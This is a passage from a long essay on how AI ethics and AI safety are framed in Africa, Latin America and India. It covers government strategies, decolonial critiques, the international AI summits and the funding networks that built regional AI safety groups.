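- Malfunction includes biased lending software, medical tools that stop working when the electricity fails, and models that fit Africa poorly because their training data is mostly European and American.
- Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre jobs, the water that data centres use, and electronic waste.

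An American ethics researcher would recognise most of this list. One subheading includes the phrase "loss of control", but the text below it is about weapons and armed groups. Militants might hijack military AI, mercenaries already use AI without oversight, and terrorists make propaganda with openly available tools. These examples are about people losing control of the technology to other people, rather than a model resisting correction.

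Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan: a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system, and an annual forum under the African Union. The warning system would include tests in more than 25 African languages. According to the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun has also called on governments to enforce their rules and not just pass laws.

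Only 11 of 41 African countries in a global index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, even counting work by private organisations. Kenya was the only one with a government framework, government action and private work. Africa also hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. This makes it hard for African groups to test the most capable models themselves, so access to computing power is a safety problem as well as a development problem.

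The list of contributors is good evidence against separate camps, at least among researchers. Rachel Adams wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about global inequality, and contributed to the African Union's strategy. Her co-author Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, and is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His biography in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists both AI safety governance and algorithmic discrimination among his interests. The 25 co-authors cite Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist who also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, for the idea of an African safety institute.

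The funding also overlapped, since Canada's International Development Research Centre helped to fund the safety agenda and supports the African Observatory on Responsible AI.

Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, is more critical of the international safety field. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes "model risks", such as deception or help with biological weapons, from "deployment risks", which depend on who uses a system and where. For example, a credit-scoring program may shut informal workers out of loans, or a welfare system may offer no way to appeal.

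Her main argument is that safety rules assume working courts, strong data-protection authorities and reliable electricity. A company's report of a flaw is useful if a regulator can act on it. Where no regulator can, a model may pass every test abroad and still do serious harm. Translation is one of her examples. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in languages that safety tests seldom cover.

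Orembo's focus on institutions is close to the tradition of AI ethics that Silva describes, but she also calls fears about advanced models legitimate. She wants a regional safety institute under the African Union because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff one alone. The institute would add African evidence to existing tests, and her proposal doesn't require anyone to stop testing for dangerous capabilities.

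### What African governments say about risk

Governments show less interest in safety than these researchers do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development, but their attention to safety varied widely.

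| Attention to safety | Strategies | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia rates fairly high in one column and low in the other. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out, so the statements may be a better guide to what leaders care about. The ratings are rough, however. Two people made them from a small, varied set of documents that left out some material because of its language.

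Iluobe and Selvan include the concerns of both the ethics and safety camps in AI safety, and they don't sort risks by camp. Their "proximate" risks are disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Their "structural" risks include the concentration of power in large companies, weaker democracy, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

One study found that governments mostly discussed proximate risks and paid almost no attention to structural ones. This is a little too strong, since the study itself reports that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism (the idea that extracting data continues colonial extraction) and the power of digital platforms. But the finding is probably right about misaligned AI, which few governments anywhere discuss at length.

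One explanation is that countries can attend to safety only once they have met basic needs. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while many people have no electricity. Iluobe and Selvan answer that countries can't wait until they are rich to deal with disinformation and job losses, which are already happening. They also argue that large technology companies influence governments' priorities. That may be true, but speeches and strategies are weak evidence of such influence.

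### Brazil's bill and Latin America's doubts about "safety"

Latin American lawmakers have mostly approached safety through rules for systems that already exist. At a February 2025 panel, published by Brookings as *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation highlighted Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate had passed. The bill followed three years of discussion with interested groups. One section on safety covers transparency, documentation and evaluations, and another requires algorithmic impact assessments and gives a detailed method for them.

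Bills in Argentina and Costa Rica, and a law in Peru, have similar requirements but are much vaguer. Levy Daniel told the panel that safety has no clear definition in Latin America and perhaps no perfect translation into Spanish. The term usually means duties that reduce harm and protect human rights throughout the life of a system. The main concerns are bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight, all familiar from English-language AI ethics.

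Levy Daniel thought Latin America's dependence on foreign technology needed more attention. Companies elsewhere design most of the systems that people in the region use, and public bodies use imported software to automate services that citizens can't opt out of. She wanted specific safety requirements for these public systems. She also warned against copying the EU's AI Act, whose risk categories had already influenced many of the region's bills.

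In Latin America, regional diplomacy has used the language of ethics more than that of safety. In 2023, representatives of 20 countries agreed on the Santiago Declaration, which drew on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. According to Levy Daniel, the initiatives from two regional ministerial summits, including a roadmap for action, don't mention safety. Others have used both. For example, *Responsible and Safe AI* (Neaher, Laforge and colleagues, 2024) is a primer written for Brazil's Igarapé Institute to help policymakers in the Global South produce benefits from AI without doing harm.

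In one respect, Latin America comes closer than Africa to the English-speaking quarrel. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an active argument over whether the region should discuss existential risk at all, with critics who follow Timnit Gebru at one end. The overview is written from the perspective of people who take catastrophic risk seriously, but it describes their debate as only beginning. The mainstream conversation is about bias, labour, surveillance and the fear that the region will always be a consumer of other countries' models.

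The larger political division is about regulation. Levy Daniel contrasted Brazil, which was willing to regulate AI, with Argentina, which wanted to deregulate and become an AI hub. She expected some governments to follow the United States under Donald Trump, which would weaken requirements against both bias and dangerous models.

### Three kinds of AI safety in India

India set up an AI safety institute in January 2025. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) calls it the first in the Global Majority. That is doubtful, because she includes Southeast Asia in the Global Majority and Singapore already had an institute.

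Indian civil society groups use the word "safety" broadly. Tattle, which works on digital safety and develops safeguards for AI, describes three kinds of work. Safety engineers try to align AI with human values and keep it predictable. Evaluators test systems for bias, exclusion and other social harm. A third group plans for catastrophic risks, especially from AI that acts on its own and resists human control.

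In this account, AI ethics is the second branch of AI safety. Tattle says it developed in response to the narrowness of safety engineering, which is hard to reconcile with Silva's description of separate origins. The third branch is even more unusual. It includes the environmental movement against AI, which an American reader would hardly expect to find beside people who worry about runaway machines. The movement is included because its campaigners, who fear for water supplies and local ecosystems, also conclude that the safest course may be to reserve AI for a few critical uses.

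Tattle's criticisms are mostly about power. It asks whether a system's funders, the governments where it operates, or its users should decide which human values it follows. It doubts that adding more varied data will remove the bias a model has already learned, and it thinks starting again would be too expensive for companies. It wants lists of risks that reflect local languages, cultures and histories. Its own list of known risks includes hallucinations, fake images, hate speech, leaked private information and environmental damage, but not loss of control, which Tattle treats as a future possibility.

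Other Indian organisations also move between the two fields. *Operationalising AI Safety*, a National Law University Delhi report by Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026), seeks a balance between AI's potential and its risks. One issue of the Digital Futures Lab newsletter reports that Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group of that name, spoke on AI and social justice at a large European festival and attended a scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore. These few organisations can't represent all of India, but they clearly don't regard safety as a rival field.

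### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles after the first meeting. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, although it continued the work on reducing risks. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

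In *The Paris AI Summit*, the ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the summit's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. The summit's declaration, which 57 states and international bodies signed, dealt with sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. But the United States and Britain refused to sign, and the three ethicists considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies couldn't agree on regulation.

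The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, also wanted less talk of safety, but he was arguing for fewer rules, including the kind that ethicists want. He told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

In an article for ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, Siddharth Yadav worried that governments were replacing safety with security, as Britain had just done in the name of its AI Safety Institute. The British technology secretary said that the renamed body would not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Yadav considers biased data and algorithms to be safety problems, so in his view a government that gives up safety is giving up fairness as well.

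The three ethicists and Yadav have similar concerns, including jobs and the environment. They disagree about the word "safety" because the ethicists associate it with human extinction and Yadav associates it with bias. Much of the apparent dispute over the summit's title therefore comes from people defining the word differently.

Some participants used the New Delhi summit to seek a larger part for the Global South in AI safety, which complicates the idea that the Global South wanted to leave safety behind. Although the summit was named after impact, researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Aneja opened the session by describing how quickly AI was spreading into critical sectors where institutions are weak and inequality is deep.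 She also complained that organisations from the Global South had too little representation.

The same complaint came up in July at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The session on safety was mainly about making national rules compatible. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that when a few countries own the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

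### Wider definitions on the Brookings panel

The panel at which Levy Daniel spoke was part of a series on safety from Global Majority perspectives by Brookings, an American think tank. Chinasa T. Okolo, who organised the series, thinks that discussions of safety have paid too much attention to speculative existential risks and too little to present harm. This is close to the distraction argument in America, but she wanted to open up the field to more people, and she described it as including both algorithmic bias and threats to human survival.

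Most of her speakers also widened the definition. Craig Ramlal, who lectures at the University of the West Indies, added cultural sensitivity, control over local data and protection against power cuts and natural disasters. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program kept the focus on advanced systems but included present risks that could grow with them. She thought open models could help African researchers study safety, as long as foreign companies weren't the only ones deciding what to release.

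Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had the narrowest focus, which was national security. He was especially concerned about the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia, which have hundreds of thousands of workers and could use AI to clone voices or automate fraud. He wanted the people who test models to learn how such criminals operate. This is conventional safety work on misuse, applied to a threat that matters more in Southeast Asia than in London.

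Only Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student in Australia, attacked the field of AI safety outright. He said the AI safety movement "has failed" and had become a "technological theology" that chased imaginary futures while data centres used up water and energy. Later in the discussion he said people in his region were "in AI safety" to make sure AI served them, and spoke hopefully of Australia's voluntary safety standard. He seems to reject the movement and its priorities more than the goal of making AI safe.

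The panel's liveliest disagreement was over computing power, and neither position belongs to AI ethics or AI safety. Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke wanted countries to have their own computing power, arguing that governments won't want foreigners to process sensitive data and that a foreign model may shape how people understand the world. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should spend millions or billions on data centres that might soon be out of date. He suggested sharing access to the best systems instead, much as countries shared vaccines.

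### Development, exclusion and dangers from abroad

The African debate can be described fairly well as one between promoting development and preventing exclusion, but the two aims are not always opposed. Concern about exclusion can be a reason to spread AI, because people without electricity or an internet connection cannot use it. It can also be a reason for caution, because a program may reject a street trader's loan application. The African Union makes both arguments in the same strategy.

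The idea fits Latin America and India less well. In Latin America the clearest conflict is between governments that want regulation and governments that don't, and the Indian evidence comes mostly from organisations that already work on digital harm. An emphasis on growth isn't unique to poorer countries either, since Japan and South Korea also put promoting AI first. This emphasis shows what governments want from AI, but it can't show whether ethics and safety specialists get along.

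Treating development as the main issue also faces a serious objection. Countries that build no advanced models could still suffer if a model escapes control or helps somebody make a weapon or attack a bank, and they would have had little influence over the decisions that led to the disaster. Abungu argues that, because of such dangers, Global South countries need to care about highly capable AI. Iluobe and Selvan add that choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so governments that wait may find that others have already made the rules. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes.

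This objection is convincing about exposure to danger, but it is less clear what a government with few experts and little computing power should do about that danger. Segun and colleagues want to pool expertise in one African institute. Chege suggests that African researchers specialise in neglected tests, which would give their governments something to bargain with. Kraprayoon reported that several Southeast Asian countries were considering a joint safety network because they couldn't each staff an institute. He compared their position between America and China with that of the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War, and thought they could press both powers to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities and to share the benefits of AI.

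## Decolonial and data-colonialism critiques

Before Kraprayoon, the media scholar Ulises Mejias also took the Non-Aligned Movement as a model, proposing a Non-Aligned Technology Movement in 2020. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes it as a plan to replace technology that keeps developing countries dependent with technology that supports their self-determination. Mejias is one of several writers who explain AI's unequal benefits and harms through the history of colonialism. They object to AI ethics and AI safety for similar reasons, but they have closer academic ties to AI ethics and direct most of their criticism at technology companies.

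### Extraction after colonial rule

In *Data colonialism*, a media studies article, Couldry and Mejias (2018) argue that extracting data continues the colonial extraction of land and labour. In a later summary, Couldry and Mejias (2022) agree with critics of "surveillance capitalism", such as Shoshana Zuboff, that companies continuously draw economic value from people's lives through data. But they see this as part of a much older relationship between colonialism and capitalism. The resources European powers amassed from around the world fuelled industrial capitalism, so Couldry and Mejias think an account of capitalism alone leaves out its origins. They apply their critique to China as well as to North America and Europe.

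Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, describes a more direct relationship, between Western companies and African users. She writes that colonial states used force, while companies now offer algorithms as solutions to social problems. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images and other data. In her view, the company gave itself the authority to decide what counted as knowledge about Africans and justified this as humanitarian aid. She also worries about dependence. Nigeria imports 90% of its software, according to a source she cites, and local programmers mostly write add-ons.

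Birhane says she objects to the business model of the largest companies. She does not reject AI, or even all Western AI, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's model for detecting disease in cassava plants.

The most systematic of these critiques came partly from inside the industry. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies decolonial theory to AI. When it was published, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind in London and Marie-Therese Png at Oxford, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their main concept is "coloniality", the patterns of power that survived the end of colonial rule. They identify three forms of it in AI.

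| Form | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic oppression | Automated decisions keep one social group below another | Biased policing software; identity systems that exclude minorities |
| Algorithmic exploitation | Companies or institutions take unfair advantage of people, often ones already marginalised | Badly paid data labelling; testing products where the law is weak |
| Algorithmic dispossession | Rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands | Standards written mainly by rich countries; development projects designed without the people they are for |

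Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to question their own assumptions while they build systems, and to learn from the people those systems affect. As an example, they mention software that scores how toxic a comment is. Users exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later versions. They also want communities to be able to contest an AI system and have it withdrawn, which requires political organisation as well as better engineering.

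### Ethics principles and the idea of the person

Critics argue that AI ethics presents its principles as universal when they come from a small part of the world. Goffi (2021), in *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, points out that Western governments, companies and organisations wrote most of the published codes. He accuses the European Union of presenting trustworthiness as a moral duty when its real aim is to compete with America and China. The accusation goes too far if it implies concealment, because the European Commission was open about its commercial purpose, but his question of why a European code should apply to everyone is still fair.

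Birhane objects that many of the principles are "firmly utilitarian", meaning they aim for the best outcome for the greatest number of people, and says that solutions centred on minorities are therefore never sought. Her description doesn't fit the European guidelines well, since they treat human dignity as absolute. It fits AI safety better, at least as Bristow and colleagues describe that field's values. Goffi's criticism is almost the opposite. He thinks the codes use a superficial version of duty-based ethics to hide economic interests.

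A deeper version of the charge is that the principles of privacy and autonomy assume an individual who exists apart from other people and has their own interests. Under *ubuntu*, a family of African values, someone becomes an authentic human being only as part of a larger community. Buddhist philosophers deny that there is a permanent self, and one scholar has concluded from this that worries about privacy are unfounded.

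In *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, Ziesche (2023) tested how serious this conflict is by comparing ten concepts from outside the West with four lists of Western principles, including the EU's seven requirements. He judged seven of the concepts fully compatible with Western AI ethics, three partly compatible and none incompatible. For example, Western research on fairness has concentrated on race and gender. Caste and religion also matter in India, and researchers can simply add them.

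The three concepts that fitted only partly were *ubuntu*, the Buddhist denial of the self, and a group of Confucian values such as social harmony. All three challenge the idea of the separate individual, which is where the critics locate the conflict, though the results otherwise seem to support universal principles. Ziesche suggests that AI systems should protect the privacy of those who want it, while others may be indifferent. This compromise is practical, but it leaves the matter to individual choice and so assumes the idea of the person that these concepts challenge.

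### Who speaks for humanity

These writers discuss AI safety less, so their case against it has to be pieced together from passages in several papers. Mohamed and colleagues criticise the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. They call both issues critical, but complain that the drafters overlooked people in conflict zones in developing countries, who would suffer first from new dangers to peace, and did not ask whose values the principles represented. Their first criticism probably reads the principles too narrowly, because AI4People drew general ethical principles from the same list.

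The complaint about values also applies to technical safety research, where engineers try to close the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues ask which people those are, and who has the power to put their wishes into the system. One of their examples is a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients because it judged need by past medical spending. An ethics researcher would call this discrimination, and a safety researcher could call it a badly specified goal, since spending was a poor measure of illness.

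Png argues that governments, companies and elite institutions in Western Europe, North America and China have far more say in defining harm than the people whom AI harms. The 2023 statement on extinction, published after her paper, is an obvious target for such criticism because the heads of three Western AI companies helped to declare what the whole world's priority should be. Their power is a good reason for other countries to want their own assessment of the danger, though it doesn't make the warning false.

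Png treats "AI ethics, safety, and governance" in the Global North as a single field, with concerns ranging from runaway AI and autonomous weapons to bias and explainability. She finds that it leaves out mining, trade rules, patents, the ownership of cables and data centres, and the treatment of workers. From this point of view, the two camps disagree with each other but overlook the same issues.

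### The people who label data

Many AI systems learn from images and text that people have labelled. Both AI ethics and AI safety need this work. Testing face recognition for racial bias requires labelled faces, and building a filter for dangerous content requires people to read and label examples of it.

Mohamed and colleagues write that these workers' jobs bring income and flexible hours to places that need them, but that the pay is very low and the companies give little thought to working conditions or support. In extreme cases the workers are prisoners. Many of the workers live in former colonies, which Mohamed and colleagues take as partial evidence that the industry follows colonial patterns.

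Png adds that some employers have withheld pay, and that weak labour laws leave workers with little protection. She names Samasource and Amazon Mechanical Turk among the businesses that contract such labour, and acknowledges that they provide jobs. She says officials exclude labellers from discussions of AI policy as "unskilled", although labellers know more than most experts about how companies produce training data. She sees unions and worker coalitions as a way to bring that knowledge into policy discussions.

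Neither paper supports this argument with wage figures or follows a particular group of workers. That makes it hard to tell how far data labelling differs from other outsourced work, such as sewing clothes or answering telephones, where companies also look for cheap labour and weak regulation.

### Loans, elections and identity cards in Kenya

The critics write more about Kenyans as users, voters and citizens than about Kenyan labellers. Birhane, for example, criticises digital lending, in which lenders judge borrowers by data from their phones, including browsing history and location. She argues that the industry profits by keeping poor people in debt, and compares it to colonial mining. She also notes that two of Kenya's most prominent loan apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California.

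Her figures for Safaricom, the company behind the mobile-money service M-Pesa, complicate the comparison because the Kenyan government owned 35% of the shares at the time. The British company Vodafone controlled 40%, and other investors, mostly foreign, held 25%.

In another example, Mohamed and colleagues say that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica tested its methods on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in America and Britain. They say it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. The dates support this account better for Nigeria than for Kenya, whose election came after the 2016 American presidential election. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why the firm's conduct became an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies.

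The clearest case of resistance is the legal challenge to Kenya's planned national biometric identity system. People needed a birth certificate or an existing identity card to enrol, and Birhane explains that some ethnic and religious minorities have long had trouble getting these documents. Without enrolment, they could find it difficult to work, travel or register a business. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission went to court, and in January 2020 the High Court delayed the programme.

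Png reports that the two groups argued the system violated the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination in Kenya's constitution. European ethics guidelines protect much the same rights. Kenyans used these rights against their own state, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such principles are simply Western values imposed on Africa. Even if the principles spread through unequal power, they may still be useful to people who have little power.

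### Where the critics publish and whom they attack

The decolonial critics are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety in where they publish and whom they cite. Png presented her paper at the fairness conference FAccT, and it also appeared as Png (2023) in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Mohamed and colleagues published in a philosophy journal and Birhane in a law and technology journal. Couldry and Mejias are further from AI ethics, and in *Making data colonialism liveable* they place their work between social theory, decolonial theory and critical data studies.

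They also all cite Ruha Benjamin, an American scholar of race and technology whose work is familiar in AI ethics, and Png cites each of the others. Unusually, Mohamed and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and include technical safety, alongside fairness, in the practice they want to reform. They ask safety researchers to consider social safety in addition to technical safety.

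AI safety researchers have taken more interest in Birhane's technical work, which the Singapore Consensus cites, than in her account of colonialism. She presented the colonial argument to a technical audience in 2019, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The talk was part of a workshop on machine learning for the developing world, so the audience was probably more receptive than most.

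None of these writers treats AI safety as the main target. Birhane criticises technology companies, corporate and academic ethics boards, and African enthusiasts who adopt anything described as AI. Goffi, who belonged to an AI ethics institute in Paris, criticises European regulators. Their arguments apply to both AI ethics and AI safety. But these writers mostly work in or near AI ethics, and an American safety researcher could easily take their arguments for another attack from that side.

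They also mostly wrote from the North. Birhane was a doctoral student in Dublin, and DeepMind is the kind of company that Mohamed and colleagues describe as a centre of technological power. They include themselves among the practitioners who should ask critical questions, and warn against "speaking for the oppressed". Their location doesn't refute their arguments, but it means this literature can't stand in for the views of people in Africa or Latin America.

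### Whether the comparison with colonialism goes too far

Describing data collection as colonialism may exaggerate its harm and trivialise colonial rule, because colonial powers seized land and enslaved people, while somebody who gives personal data to a social network loses much less. Birhane accepts that the methods differ and compares the aims, which she sees as domination and wealth. Mohamed and colleagues have a better answer, because they claim only that some patterns of power outlived colonial rule. They also admit that decolonial theory can reduce people's lives to crude opposites such as "North and South".

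It is less clear what colonial history explains that poverty and weak laws do not. Poverty and weak laws are enough to make sense of Cambridge Analytica's choice of countries and a company's search for cheap labellers. Mohamed and colleagues would reply that colonialism helped to create the poverty, and they cite economic research linking present inequality to colonial activity. This is a reasonable point about causes, but it makes little difference to the remedy, since better labour and data protection laws would help whatever caused the problem.

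Birhane reports that software from the company Vumacam, used with surveillance cameras in Johannesburg, tends to flag black people as behaving unusually, most often manual workers. South Africans who remember the passbooks that the apartheid state used to segregate them have reason to see this as worse than the high rate of false alarms an engineer might see, and to reject the system even if its accuracy improves.

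### Whether it excuses governments at home

Although these writers describe foreign companies as colonisers, they mostly don't let a government that buys the companies' surveillance software present itself as another victim. Birhane criticises Kenya's identity system and the introduction of facial recognition in Harare and Kampala. At a technology conference in Tangier in 2019, she found ministers and officials so eager for AI that the few people who spoke about possible harm got little attention. Png acknowledges that governments and citizens often want different things, and gives the Kenyan lawsuit as an example.

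The danger is greater when states adopt the language. Png hopes alliances of developing countries can resist dependence on Northern companies, and she considers control over data essential if those countries are to benefit from AI. But a government that keeps its citizens' data at home can also use it to watch them. She quotes a warning against accepting claims of sovereignty uncritically, and notes that indigenous peoples may want to control their own data against the wishes of the state. Chinese officials already make a related argument, as when Wang Lihong complained about foreign training data.

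### Whether it underrates a danger to everyone

People in AI safety can object that the history of colonialism is irrelevant because a model beyond human control would threaten Kenyans as much as Californians. The critics do say very little about how to prevent loss of control. Their main papers appeared between 2018 and 2022, when the subject was more speculative than it is now.

They can reply that a shared danger may not affect every country equally, since those with weak hospitals, power grids and courts would find it harder to recover. The critique is also compatible with concern about catastrophe. Ziesche connects the Māori concept of *mauri*, the quality of being alive, with the danger of human extinction, and says that Western AI ethics has neglected that danger. In a paper for the youth organisation Encode, Gitobu (2025) asked for more representation from the Global South at an AI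 safety summit. He argued that this would make international rules more legitimate and stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

Png would consider a seat at a summit only a first step, because organisers can include people without giving them any power over the agenda. She argues for giving them that power largely on the grounds that people who suffer a harm understand it best. This argument is convincing for unpaid wages or a faulty identity system, but weaker for a catastrophic loss of control, which nobody has lived through. But a few companies are also deciding how much risk everyone else should bear, and people don't need technical expertise to have a right to refuse that risk.

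## Organisations that carried the two camps abroad

In Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of the groups that work on catastrophic risk grew out of American and British courses, fellowships and grants, often with links to effective altruism. AI ethics has also spread through fellowships and partner organisations. Several of the catastrophic-risk groups have gone beyond their sponsors' focus by adding work on discrimination, surveillance or disinformation, and there is little sign that they see AI ethics as a rival.

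### From an online course to a research project

Jaco du Toit, a computer scientist from Cape Town, went through most of the usual stages of AI safety training in about seven months. He had already written a master's thesis on language models at Stellenbosch University. According to his website, du Toit then did the following:

1. In September 2024 he started an online course on alignment from BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that prepares people for work on AI safety.
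2. In November he attended Condor Camp South Africa, a week-long programme for people considering a career in the field.
3. From January to March 2025 he helped to build tests for AI agents under a bounty programme of Britain's AI Security Institute.
4. In February he began a course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction.
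5. In March he joined a project on early signs of dangerous capabilities with Leo Hyams, the founder of AI Safety South Africa.

British and American institutions provided much of his training, but the research project began with somebody from his own city.

Other people enter through a university group. In 2023 the effective altruism society at the University of Cape Town used money from the Centre for Effective Altruism to hold a workshop at IndabaX, a South African machine-learning conference (Effective Altruism UCT, *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*, 2023). One speaker, Benjamin Sturgeon, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risk. The grant was $12,000 for research and for organising reading groups, projects and hackathons (Longterm Wiki, *4 month salary for independent research and AIS field building*). Sturgeon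 later became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa.

National effective altruism organisations also supply staff to AI safety groups. AI Safety Nigeria told donors on Manifund, a funding website, that its co-executive director worked for Effective Altruism South Africa and that another leader belonged to the movement's Nigerian branch. In Hong Kong, the managing director of the local effective altruism organisation is on the AI safety group's team, according to the group's Manifund application. Occasionally a foreign organisation opens its own office, as FAR.AI did in Singapore (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*).

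Some of these groups are tiny. AI Safety East Africa asked Manifund donors for as little as $500 to support its volunteers. The groups also tend to direct their best people towards the same few programmes. ASH Nigeria, a hub for young African researchers, lists BlueDot, a Cambridge fellowship, Anthropic's fellowship and the Effective Altruism Forum among the international programmes and websites it connects them with.

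### AI Safety South Africa and its funders

Hyams's organisation was first called AI Safety Cape Town. In *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, Hyams writes that 18 volunteers taught its pilot course and 76 people finished it. He then asked donors for $220 per volunteer but raised nothing. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports that two other courses had more than 100 participants each, and also lists larger grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism and the largest funder here apart from the British government.

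| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support for AI Safety South Africa |
| UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Research on how to test AI models |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | The 2026 fellowship in Cape Town |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000, pledged with conditions | The same fellowship |

More than 1,000 people applied for the three-month fellowship. At the time of the appeal, the organisers had money for only six places, at about $20,500 each. Fellows were to study what happens when many AI agents interact, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to machines. The organisers wanted to give Africans a way into AI safety and to offer researchers from anywhere, including those who have trouble getting visas, a cheaper base than Britain or America. The size of the Cape Town scene is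 therefore a poor measure of how many South Africans worry about catastrophe.

Hyams describes his organisation somewhat differently to different audiences. On his donor profile, *Leo Hyams*, he says that it focuses on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI. TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* (2025) introduced its work to South African readers by citing risks "from biased systems to unchecked automation", though the newspaper may have chosen those words. On the donation page *AI Safety South Africa*, the organisation asks people to consider how private companies are developing powerful AI, "by whom, and for whom", a question that an ethics researcher could have written.

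Separate funding in Cape Town supports work based on a different idea of safety. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town, and the hub works with a partner that previously concentrated on responsible AI (Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*). The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists studies of gender-based violence involving AI, tools for detecting disinformation in African languages, and attacks on African-trained systems to find their weaknesses. These subjects come largely from AI ethics and content moderation, unlike the fellowship's, which come from AI safety.

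The same people are involved in both. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who directs the university's AI programme, helps to lead the hub and supported the fellowship. The Global Center on AI Governance says that the hub's partner, founded by Rachel Adams, has also "significantly expanded" its work on AI safety. The two funding streams seem to have brought more people into one small community in Cape Town rather than creating two camps.

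### How ILINA's topics changed

When the ILINA Program (2024) advertised for new applicants, it had been running a seminar and a fellowship for two years. Undergraduates could attend the 12-week seminar in Nairobi or online. Fellows, who were recent graduates, then spent at least 20 hours a week on a research project and received $3,500. They could work on AI governance, alignment, pandemics or animal welfare. That combination is familiar in effective altruism but makes little sense as an African policy agenda.

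ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, had links to several institutions that study catastrophic risk. He studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard, became a doctoral student at Cambridge, and was affiliated with the Legal Priorities Project (CSER's *Cecil Abungu*). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $294,000 to him for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. His own work covered both algorithmic discrimination and traditional African thought about the long-term future.

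His connections probably helped with later funding. Manifund uses regranting, in which a donor gives people who know the field a budget to spend on projects they choose. On Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* requests stipends of $12,000 and money for conference travel, so that ILINA could pay roughly what other fellowships on existential risk paid. One supporter described backing the request as "betting on the founder". Regranting can get money to a small organisation quickly, but getting that money must be much harder for a Kenyan whom nobody in the network knows.

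The research topics have moved towards African concerns. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* defines the AI safety mission as preventing catastrophic or existential risks. One suggested topic was how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about these risks. A decolonial critic would object that ILINA had already decided what those governments should worry about and was looking for ways to persuade them.

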